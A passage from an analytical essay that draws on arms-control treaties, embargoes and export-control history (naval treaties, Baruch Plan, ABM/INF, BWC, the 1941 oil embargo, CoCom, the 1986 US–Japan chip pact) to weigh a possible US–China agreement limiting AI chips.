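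The treaty also helped the development of the aircraft carrier, which would replace the battleship. It allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each and Japan 81,000, though these navies had hardly any at the time. It also let each country convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. The American conversions, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, used about half of the country's carrier allowance at their official weight. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Somogyi and Blanton think the negotiators probably did not intend to help carrier development.

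Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers but failed to agree. France and Italy stayed away, Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers, and an American admiral threatened the Japanese with a race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth". After the stock-market crash of 1929, all three governments wanted to save money again, and they reached an agreement in London in April 1930. Japan got about 70% of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers, the type its admirals cared about most. To soften this, the United States promised to finish its last heavy cruisers late, so that Japan's ratio in heavy cruisers would be 72% in 1935 and then fall.

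The compromise split the Japanese government. Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, had sworn in 1922 that war with America began the day Japan accepted 60%. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, answered that without a treaty Japan would face a race it could not win. He needed the emperor's support to prevail. Six weeks after he won final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died the following year. Katō's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of the navy's senior posts.

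In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. When talks reopened in London a year later, its delegates demanded the same ceiling for all three navies. The Americans and British refused, and the Japanese walked out on 15 January 1936. Dingman finds that this caused little alarm at the time. The *Los Angeles Times* welcomed a naval race, and leaders in Washington and London assumed they would win it. The limits on Japan lapsed at the end of 1936, so Japan broke no treaty in 1937 when it secretly began building *Yamato*, the most heavily armed battleship ever made.

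### Twelve years of restraint, or a truce?

On a favourable reading, the treaties produced more than a decade of restraint. Neither the United States nor Japan started a new battleship between 1922 and 1937. According to Dingman, historians now generally agree that the limits improved relations and cut defence spending. Krepon calls the building holiday a fiction because the competition moved to cruisers and submarines. That seems too harsh, since a cruiser was less than a third the size of a new battleship. But the tonnage figures overstate the treaty's own effect, because Congress might have refused to fund many of the American ships anyway.

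Maurer views the treaty less favourably, as only a truce that ended when Japan's leaders wanted a race. The economic case for it also disappeared. In the 1920s governments thought that cutting arms spending would revive their economies, but by the mid-1930s they had found that building warships created jobs.

Katō Kanji, a Japanese admiral, wanted to break the Washington Naval Treaty from the first day, but for twelve years Japanese cabinets overruled him and his allies. The limits lasted until the cabinets lost control of the navy, which no inspector could have prevented. An agreement on chips would likewise depend on who wins arguments inside the Chinese and American governments years after their leaders sign it.

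Critics later blamed the treaties for leaving the United States unprepared for the Pacific war. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a standard naval history of the war, thought the navy would have been better prepared without any of them. Henry Stimson, who had negotiated the London treaty, replied that Congress and the president had failed to build the ships it allowed. Krepon supports Stimson, noting that American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942. Japan's two years' notice of withdrawal gave Washington a warning, but Washington responded slowly.

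### Why Moscow refused the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Under a plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own all dangerous nuclear materials and plants, and no country could build a bomb. The plan is the main precedent for proposals to put AI chips under joint control.

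The order of the steps was the main difficulty. Other countries would first have to open their territory to inspectors and give up their own programmes, and the United States would hand over its bombs only once the system was working. Baruch also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, when the United States could count on a majority in the UN. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying the bombs first and working out controls afterwards. Neither side would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

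*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several discuss this failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the growing hostility of the early Cold War, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Stalin's bomb programme was already under way, so he might well have refused fairer terms too.

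Even so, the plan required the weaker side to accept its weakness before it could discuss equality. A freeze on AI chips at today's levels would put China in the same position. Japan accepted a lower ratio in 1922, but it could already build battleships as good as America's, and it got the ban on Pacific bases in return.

### The ABM Treaty, SALT I and multiple warheads

The superpowers first agreed to limit their main nuclear forces in 1972, when each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. If one country could stop a hundred missiles, it could strike first, destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground and shoot down the few launched in return. The other country would see this and either build many more missiles or fire early in a crisis.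 With little defence on either side, both countries had less reason to strike first or build more missiles.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks also produced an interim agreement, usually called SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States kept 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union kept about 1,600. Each side counted the other's silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

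Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Both countries were developing missiles that carried several warheads, each able to hit a different target, and SALT I did not limit them. By 1975 the United States had put three-warhead missiles into 550 of its silos, which raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without adding any launchers. The Soviet Union followed with its own multiple-warhead missiles within a few years.

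Putting multiple warheads on each missile made a first strike more attractive, the danger the ABM Treaty was meant to reduce. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. It would have to use two single-warhead missiles to destroy one silo, but a single missile with ten warheads could destroy five. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations as Nixon's adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about multiple warheads before the United States deployed them.

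A treaty that limited the number of AI chips but not their performance would have the same weakness. Nvidia already puts two logic dies in one package, so the treaty would have to limit total computing power.

The interim agreement expired in 1977. Its successor never took effect, though both countries mostly kept to the successor's limits until 1986. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States found the radar by satellite in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States kept to the treaty during those six years despite the breach.

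### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, about two-thirds of which were Soviet. The Soviet Union accepted the larger cut in exchange for the removal of American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, where they could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

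Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits to former bases. A total ban made their work easier than a ceiling would have, because even one banned missile was a violation. But the Soviet Union could still make a longer-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. American inspectors therefore lived outside the factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked large loads leaving it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

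Inspection at the gate was a practical answer to the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors could check whether the factory was shipping banned missiles without seeing how it made the permitted ones. Earlier Soviet leaders had rejected on-site inspection as spying, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it, and this change of leader helped more than new technology did.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on building those. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles in the banned range, which gave the United States another reason to leave.

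### A ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones.

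The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that looked like a civilian drug company. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Western governments had suspicions about the programme but learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

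The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for an agreement on AI. Equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so analysts cannot tell a weapons plant from a drug factory in satellite images. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the visits would miss violations and expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. A ban on military uses of AI would be hard to verify for the same reason, though a limit on the total number of chips would avoid part of the problem.

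The convention is still in force, and most of its members seem to obey it, but it did not restrain the rival whose programme mattered most to the United States.

### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The treaty broke down in stages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

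Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump wanted a better treaty that included China. In their podcast that month, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those talks seem to have made no progress. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good," 2026).

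Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised talks on nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce weapons. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, adds that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have over 5,000. Beijing wants the American and Russian arsenals cut substantially before it accepts any limit.

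Averre (2026), in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, predicted a disappointing summit because the American, Russian and Chinese governments have contradictory goals. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers, but three-way limits are harder, partly because a cautious government may want as many weapons as the other two combined. If the United States must match Russia plus China, and Russia must match the United States plus China, the only ceiling for China that satisfies both is zero. A chip agreement would be easier in this respect, since only two countries have large chip totals.

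### Do the nuclear lessons apply to AI?

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) argue that the Cold War superpowers discovered common interests while they were still trying to defeat each other. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries and terrorists, and to avoid a war that would destroy them. Kissinger and Allison therefore recommend that the American and Chinese leaders begin with private talks on AI's dangers, and that governments later work towards an international agency. They reject a pause in AI development and a global authority because similar proposals for nuclear weapons failed.

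They also name three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead the work on AI, AI is digital and hard to observe, and it changes too fast for long negotiations. The second difference matters less for chips, which are physical objects. Hatz finds several researchers who would control chips much as governments control uranium. Among them, Sastry and colleagues warn that chips emit no radiation that a detector could find, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent of a trained model that anyone can copy. The third difference isn't decisive either, since Hughes got his treaty in under three months. However, he was negotiating with governments that owned the ships, whereas private companies lead the work on AI.

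In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson calls for a new détente, like the relaxation of tension that the superpowers attempted in the 1970s. He worries that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found security flaws in widely used software, might lead China to expect a crippling cyberattack and seize control of Taiwan's chip exports first. Ferguson wants the United States and China to stop the spread of models this powerful, as the superpowers tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

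Ferguson says the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but he argues that China should negotiate now, while it is behind, because its weakness exposes it to American attack. This is sound advice, but it is doubtful that China will follow it. China is also behind and exposed in nuclear weapons, and it has refused limits for that reason. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, likewise argue that the superpowers agreed to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other. Japan in 1922 is a better example for Ferguson, because it signed a treaty while it was behind.

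Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They expect an agreement to bind the United States more than China, because American courts and agencies would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies cheat. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone down because it is behind. They cite the Soviet record on arms treaties and Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about but did not punish.

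The Biological Weapons Convention strongly supports their case. Their argument about who is bound is also stronger now than when Morison made a similar one about the navy. Congress was not going to build many more battleships in the 1920s even without a treaty, but American companies are buying all the AI chips they can get, so a ceiling would limit them.

The history of cheating is less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The Soviet Union hid its huge germ-weapons programme under a treaty that had no inspectors. Under the INF treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed thousands of missiles while inspections were under way, and the Russian missile tests that the United States complained about in 2014 came after those inspections had ended. These few cases suggest that a treaty's provisions for inspection matter as well as the character of the government that signs it.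 They do not prove that inspection prevents cheating, because a government that plans to cheat may refuse inspectors.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that AI cannot be counted and capped like missiles, since the same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack. (According to an endnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument.) Instead they want Washington and its allies to deny China chips and chip-making tools. They cite independent estimates that these choke points have a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could make it ten. But their own evidence of smuggling and of Chinese firms renting chips through cloud services shows how badly governments track chips today. If better tracking could make a one-sided ban work, it would also help verify a mutual limit, though that would still be harder to enforce because inspectors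 would have to find chips made inside China.

Hatz argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons can be useful without being close, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, warns them about mistakes, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is reasonable, but the selection of the 43 works favours it, because Hatz included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. That left out people who think there are no lessons to draw. Many of the works also rely on the same few events, and Zaidi and Dafoe admit that their study of the Baruch Plan has a sample of one.

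### What the agreements that lasted had in common

The table compares the terms that seem to have mattered most. It leaves out each weapon's military value and horror, which Scharre and Lamberth emphasise.

| Agreement | Why both sides wanted it | Way to see cheating | What the dissatisfied or weaker side got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Cost of the race | Ships visible in the yards | No new American bases near Japan |
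| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences would prompt more missiles | Satellites | Equal limits |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Danger of sudden attack in Europe | Satellites and inspectors | Removal of the Pershing missiles |
| New START, 2010 | Cost and predictability | Satellites and inspectors | Equal limits |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | They did not agree on it | Inspectors, before disarmament | A promise of later equality |
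| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Moscow wanted to keep its weapons | None | Equal terms on paper |

The first four treaties lasted between 14 and 31 years. In each, both sides had their own reasons to want the limits, could detect large violations and got something in return. All four left another kind of weapon open to competition, which probably made them easier to sign, because a navy that gave up battleships could still have cruisers. As a result, the treaties slowed one part of the race but sped up others.

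The United States does not yet have a strong domestic reason to limit AI chips. In 1921 Congress was reluctant to pay for battleships, but today private companies buy most AI chips by choice. Ferguson reports that 76% of Americans in a recent poll wanted AI regulated, and that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects in 2025. This public resistance could become the sort of pressure that forced Harding to call a conference, but so far most of it concerns electricity bills, jobs and children rather than rivalry with China.

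Washington would also have to offer terms that China would accept. Japan thought a limit of 60% of the American battleship fleet was humiliating and accepted this limit only in return for compensation. China has about a seventh of America's AI compute. If the two countries adopted the 1922 ratio and the United States stopped adding compute, China could increase its own more than fourfold before reaching the limit. American export controls exist to prevent such growth.

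## Embargoes and trade agreements over strategic goods

The treaties in the last section limited weapons that governments owned, but AI chips are goods that companies buy and sell. Governments have often tried to keep such goods from a rival and have occasionally bargained over who may sell them. People who fear a war over chips usually point to 1941, when the United States cut off Japan's oil and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months later.

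### How Washington cut off Japan's oil

Japan imported about 90% of its oil, according to the historian Michael Barnhart in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*. Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”* reports that the United States produced more than 60% of the world's oil and supplied about 80% of Japan's oil imports. About 70% of Japan's oil therefore came from the country its navy regarded as its main enemy.

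Barnhart explains that the Japanese army had worried about this kind of dependence since the First World War. From its studies, the army concluded that Germany lost because its war economy needed imports the British navy could stop, and that Japan was even more exposed. The army decided to conquer territory that had the resources, starting with Manchuria in 1931. But the wider war in China from 1937 used up the supplies that conquest was meant to secure.

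The United States restricted trade with Japan in steps. It ended the two countries' commercial treaty in January 1940 and began restricting exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal that July. The fuel rule applied to fuel of 87 octane and above, so Japan bought fuel just below the limit. Nvidia later designed its H20 chip in a similar way, to stay within American rules on sales to China.

In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could attack Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japan's assets on 25 July, and Britain and the Dutch soon did the same. President Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing, but Japan now needed permission both to ship the oil and to pay for it with frozen dollars. A three-man committee controlled the payments, and Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, dominated it. The Globalist's *The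 Day That Lives in Infamy* says Acheson wanted a "bullet-proof freeze" and claimed it would not provoke war. The committee did not release the money, and the shipments stopped.

Historians disagree about whether Acheson did this on purpose. 안 (2024) describes the two standard accounts in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* ("From the American asset freeze of 1941 to a de facto embargo on Japan"). Irvine Anderson blames a "bureaucratic tangle", while Jonathan Utley blames Acheson. In both accounts, Roosevelt did not choose a total embargo in July. He accepted it afterwards and, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Path Through the Soviet Union and China to Pearl Harbor*, made it permanent following his August meeting with Churchill. Officials who handle chip licences today could also make a rule stricter than the president intended by leaving applications unanswered.

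### The talks that followed

Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says Japan's fuel reserves would have lasted 18 to 24 months, or less if the fighting spread. Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War* reports a roughly matching warning from the navy that by late 1942 or early 1943 Japan would be unable to support its forces anywhere in the Pacific. In September the war minister told students to economise because of the embargo, according to *Data commentary* by JACAR, Japan's archive centre for Asian history.

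Every month of talks used up oil that the navy would need if the talks failed, so Japan's leaders set themselves deadlines. The Americans were in no such hurry, and wanted Japan to leave both Indochina and China before normal trade resumed. Record (2009) argues in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, a study for the US Army War College, that this amounted to asking Japan to give up its empire, which no Japanese leader could accept.

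In November 1941 Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina if it could buy oil again. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, considered a three-month truce that would have allowed Japan some oil for civilian use. The Chinese government objected, the British had doubts, and American intelligence reported new Japanese troop movements. Hull dropped the idea and on 26 November restated the full American demands. Japan's leaders had decided on 5 November to go to war if the talks failed. The fleet was on its way to Pearl Harbor, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded.

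The truce that Hull dropped is the closest parallel in this episode to the present trade truce between Washington and Beijing. It might only have delayed the war. It failed partly because a third country, China, feared that the two rivals would settle at its expense, as Taiwan's government might fear today.

### Did the embargo cause the attack?

American officials expected Japan's weakness to restrain it. Barnhart says the prevailing view in the State Department was that Japan would never risk a war so ruinous to its economy. According to a 1941 State Department memorandum, Japan was less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by attacking the East Indies, partly because Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had left Japan open to attack from every side. Acheson said no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster, but Japan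 attacked anyway, with disastrous results for itself.

Record thinks the embargo "provoked rather than cowed" Japan, but he also calls Japanese aggression the root cause and says war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. There is good evidence that Japan was heading for war anyway. In early July, before the freeze, its leaders had approved the move into southern Indochina even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Congress had also voted in 1940 for a huge naval expansion. Japan, which had left the naval treaties, could not match that expansion, so its admirals would have expected to fall behind even with ample oil.

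The embargo may therefore have determined when Japan attacked more than it caused the attack. But a later date could have meant no attack at all, because Japan's leaders were counting on Germany to win in Europe. On 5 December 1941, two days before Pearl Harbor, the Soviet army began the counter-offensive that drove the Germans back from Moscow. If Japan had had enough oil to wait until spring, its leaders would have had to reconsider the attack. Nobody can know whether they would have changed their minds, though Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned that autumn against starting a war with so little chance of success.

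### Are chips like oil?

The investor Ray Dalio, quoted in Fortune (2023), said that "chips is like oil back then" and listed Taiwan among the disputes that could lead to war. Some supporters of the chip controls accept part of the comparison. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* calls the controls necessary but cites Japan as a reason to expect more danger from them.

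The comparison with oil is weaker than it sounds, because ships burn oil while installed chips keep working. The table shows a made-up example of a total embargo. The oil importer has stored two years' supply. The chip importer's chips last five years, so it loses a fifth of its original stock each year, and in one version its own factories replace most of the loss. The chip importer's rival starts with seven times as much compute, roughly the American lead over China, and doubles it every year.

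| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil in store | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Chips in use, no new supply | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Chips in use, 15 made at home each year | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Rival's chips in use | 700 | 1,400 | 2,800 |

After two years the oil importer's navy cannot sail. The chip importer still has most of its compute, so none of its existing work has to stop suddenly, and it faces no deadline to fight or give in. But its rival's lead has grown from 7:1 to about 31:1. A government that cares mainly about the balance of power, as in Powell's model, could find that alarming even with its own data centres still running. The chip embargo would then add to a fear of decline that builds slowly, leaving more time for talks than Japan had. It would also do less immediate military harm than an oil embargo, because weapons now in service do not need the best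 chips.

People draw the parallel most forcefully about Taiwan, which has the chip plants as the East Indies had the oil. Japan captured the oilfields in 1942 and soon had many of the wells working again. China could not restart TSMC's plants in the same way, because they need Dutch machines, imported chemicals and thousands of skilled engineers. An invasion would therefore probably leave China with fewer advanced chips than before. It might do better if it could gain control without fighting, a possibility Collins and Erickson (2023) consider in *Silicon Hegemon*.

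Chip controls could make a war over Taiwan more likely, because they weaken one of China's reasons to avoid it, its need for Taiwanese chips. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (Pottinger, 2023) considers whether the allies should withhold more of the machines and design tools for making chips, including less advanced ones, so that China keeps relying on imported chips. Roosevelt's original plan for oil was partly similar. According to the South China Morning Post's *Beware a new generation of 'Washington Warriors' bent on deterring China*, he wanted to sell Japan enough oil to continue its war in China but not enough to expand it.

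Copeland's trade-expectations theory suggests a weakness in such a policy, because Chinese leaders would know it was meant to keep them dependent and might reasonably expect Washington to use that dependence one day. Roosevelt's version also lasted only a few days before officials turned it into a full embargo.

The two embargoes differ in what the target could do to end them. Japan knew that it had to leave China, and refused. The chip controls of 2022 came with no comparable demand. That spares Beijing an ultimatum, but also leaves it with no obvious concession to offer in exchange for their removal.

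### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

Western controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc resemble the chip controls more closely than the oil embargo does. The United States and its allies ran them from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), and a linked committee covered China. The fullest comparison with today's controls is *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025).

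CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to agree lists of goods that none of them would sell, such as advanced computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. CoCom was not based on a treaty, because several governments did not want to advertise that they were restricting trade. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception, arguing that the item no longer had much military value or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. Any other member could block the sale by objecting.

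| Period | How strict the controls were | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | A short list, kept fairly well | Members agreed to control mainly military goods |
| 1970s | Thousands of exceptions a year | Détente |
| From 1980 | US pressure to control know-how and even personal computers | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1981–82 | US rules extended to European companies | Martial law in Poland |

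The United States was one of the governments asking for exceptions in the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American politicians were angry to learn that Soviet units had used trucks from a plant with Western equipment. Defence officials had already begun to argue that knowing how to make a product mattered more than the product itself. This argument made the controls much broader, because civilian and military factories use the same knowledge. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

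The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Washington imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies as well. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally, complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

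### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the trouble with suppliers

In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had more advanced propellers than any the Soviet Union had made before. The new propellers were quieter, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. Investigators traced the propellers to computer-controlled milling machines at a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, and a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba had supplied the technology in breach of CoCom's rules.

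Toshiba had turned down Soviet requests until it learned that French companies were selling similar machines. The French government later said those machines were only slightly over the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway. Suppliers in an embargo face a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that refuses a sale gains nothing if a competitor makes it. A limit agreed between Washington and Beijing would have the same weakness if several countries could supply the missing parts. The danger is smaller at the steps in making the most advanced chips that have only one seller. A Chinese buyer refused by ASML, for example, has nowhere else to get an EUV machine.

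### What the controls did to Soviet microelectronics

By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB officers worldwide were stealing foreign technology, about sixty of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75% of its militarily significant Western technology through intelligence operations. American and West German firms also helped it build its most advanced chip plant.

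Estimates of the technology gap differ. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated, from documents supplied by a Soviet defector, that the lead in microelectronics had been ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s and had fallen to four to six by the mid-1980s.

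If the later figures are right, the Soviet Union covered about sixteen years of American progress in ten. That is hard to reconcile with Lind and Mastanduno's main explanation for Soviet backwardness, that the Soviet economy could not absorb the technology it stole. They give good evidence for it. Managers had production quotas to meet and nothing to gain from new methods, and by the time engineers had copied a Western chip, Western companies were making newer ones. One Soviet chemical plant made its British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Perhaps the armed forces obtained good chips in small numbers while ordinary industry fell behind. The Pentagon also had a reason to exaggerate the losses, because it wanted tighter controls.

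Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of the subject, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power, and the evidence does not support a firmer conclusion. It suggests that controls work by delaying a rival, and that the length of the delay depends as much on the rival's economy as on the rules.

Lind and Mastanduno expect China to be a harder target than the Soviet bloc was, because its companies are much better at adopting and improving foreign technology and its trade matters far more to America's allies. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They also suggest that scarcity may speed up Chinese innovation. This may be true of software and chip design, but Huawei is still far behind Nvidia in production, where the effect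 looks more like a long delay than faster innovation.

CoCom also provides some reassurance that export controls need not lead to war. Its controls lasted 45 years, and the Soviet Union never attacked anyone to escape them. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, large oil reserves, and an economy that could run without Western chips, so it was never in Japan's position.

The embargo also did not prevent agreements on other subjects. The superpowers signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, the year the Toshiba affair became public. State Department officials sometimes wanted to ease technology controls to encourage Soviet concessions on arms control, and companies complained about a "light switch" policy that made contracts impossible to plan. But the treaty covered missiles rather than the embargoed technology, whereas an agreement on AI chips would have to limit the same goods that Washington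 is withholding.

### The US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement

In 1986 the United States and Japan settled a rivalry over chips by agreement. Japanese companies had taken most of the world market for DRAMs, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data, and American producers accused them of dumping, or selling below a fair price. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) gives a detailed history of the dispute. Irwin worked in 1986–87 for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, whose economists doubted the industry's case.

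The United States had a strong bargaining position. Its trade officials had provisionally found that Japanese producers were selling newer DRAMs below fair value, by margins of 20% to 109%. Matching duties would take effect automatically unless the two sides settled by the end of July. The House of Representatives had also voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if Japan did not open its market. The negotiators reached an agreement shortly before midnight on 30 July.

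Under the agreement, each Japanese company reported its costs to the US Commerce Department, which set a minimum price every quarter for that company's sales in the United States. A company with lower costs got a lower minimum, so efficient producers could still undercut the others. Japan also promised to "monitor" its companies' prices in the rest of the world. The American negotiators thought this obliged Japan to stop dumping everywhere, but Japan's trade ministry, MITI, later denied this.

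In a secret letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, and said it considered this possible. The American government treated the figure as a promise, but the Japanese government did not. Because the letter was secret, the Americans could not publish it to support their claim.

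### Enforcement and its costs

The price floors caused problems almost at once. The Commerce Department based the first floors on old production data, and by late September the American price of a common DRAM had nearly doubled. Chips were cheaper in Asia, so traders flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the border. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 per chip was worth about $50,000 a trip.

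MITI had no legal power to set companies' prices, so it urged them to produce less and delayed export licences for those that refused. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose only from 8.5% before the agreement to 9.0% in early 1987. To prove that dumping continued, the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into selling chips below the price floor in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators.

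In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. The tariffs on $135 million of these goods were for dumping in other countries, and those on the other $165 million were for the lack of progress on market share. The administration removed the dumping tariffs in two stages that year as Japanese prices rose, and kept the market-share tariffs until 1991. The tariffs helped MITI by persuading Japanese companies to follow its instructions.

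The companies that followed those instructions did very well. As supply fell and demand rose, the price of the same common DRAM went from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when DRAM prices would normally have fallen. Japanese producers made an estimated $1.2 billion on the next generation of the chip in 1988. Irwin cites rough estimates by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott of who gained and lost.

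| Group | Estimated gain or loss |
|---|---|
| American chip producers | +$260 million |
| Foreign chip producers | +$835 million |
| American buyers | −$1.2 billion |

On these figures, the United States lost about $940 million overall. Computer makers organised against the agreement, and the 1991 renewal dropped the price floors. It kept the 20% figure and made it public, but with a statement that it was neither a guarantee nor a minimum. Foreign companies' market share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992 and fell to about 18% by the middle of 1993.

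Irwin concludes that the agreement did little to revive the American industry. Texas Instruments and Micron were the only independent American companies still making DRAMs, and none of those that had left came back. American chip makers recovered in other products, such as Intel's processors. The market-share target probably helped sales of foreign chips in Japan, since MITI pressed Japanese companies to buy more of them, but Irwin objects to governments dividing up markets this way.

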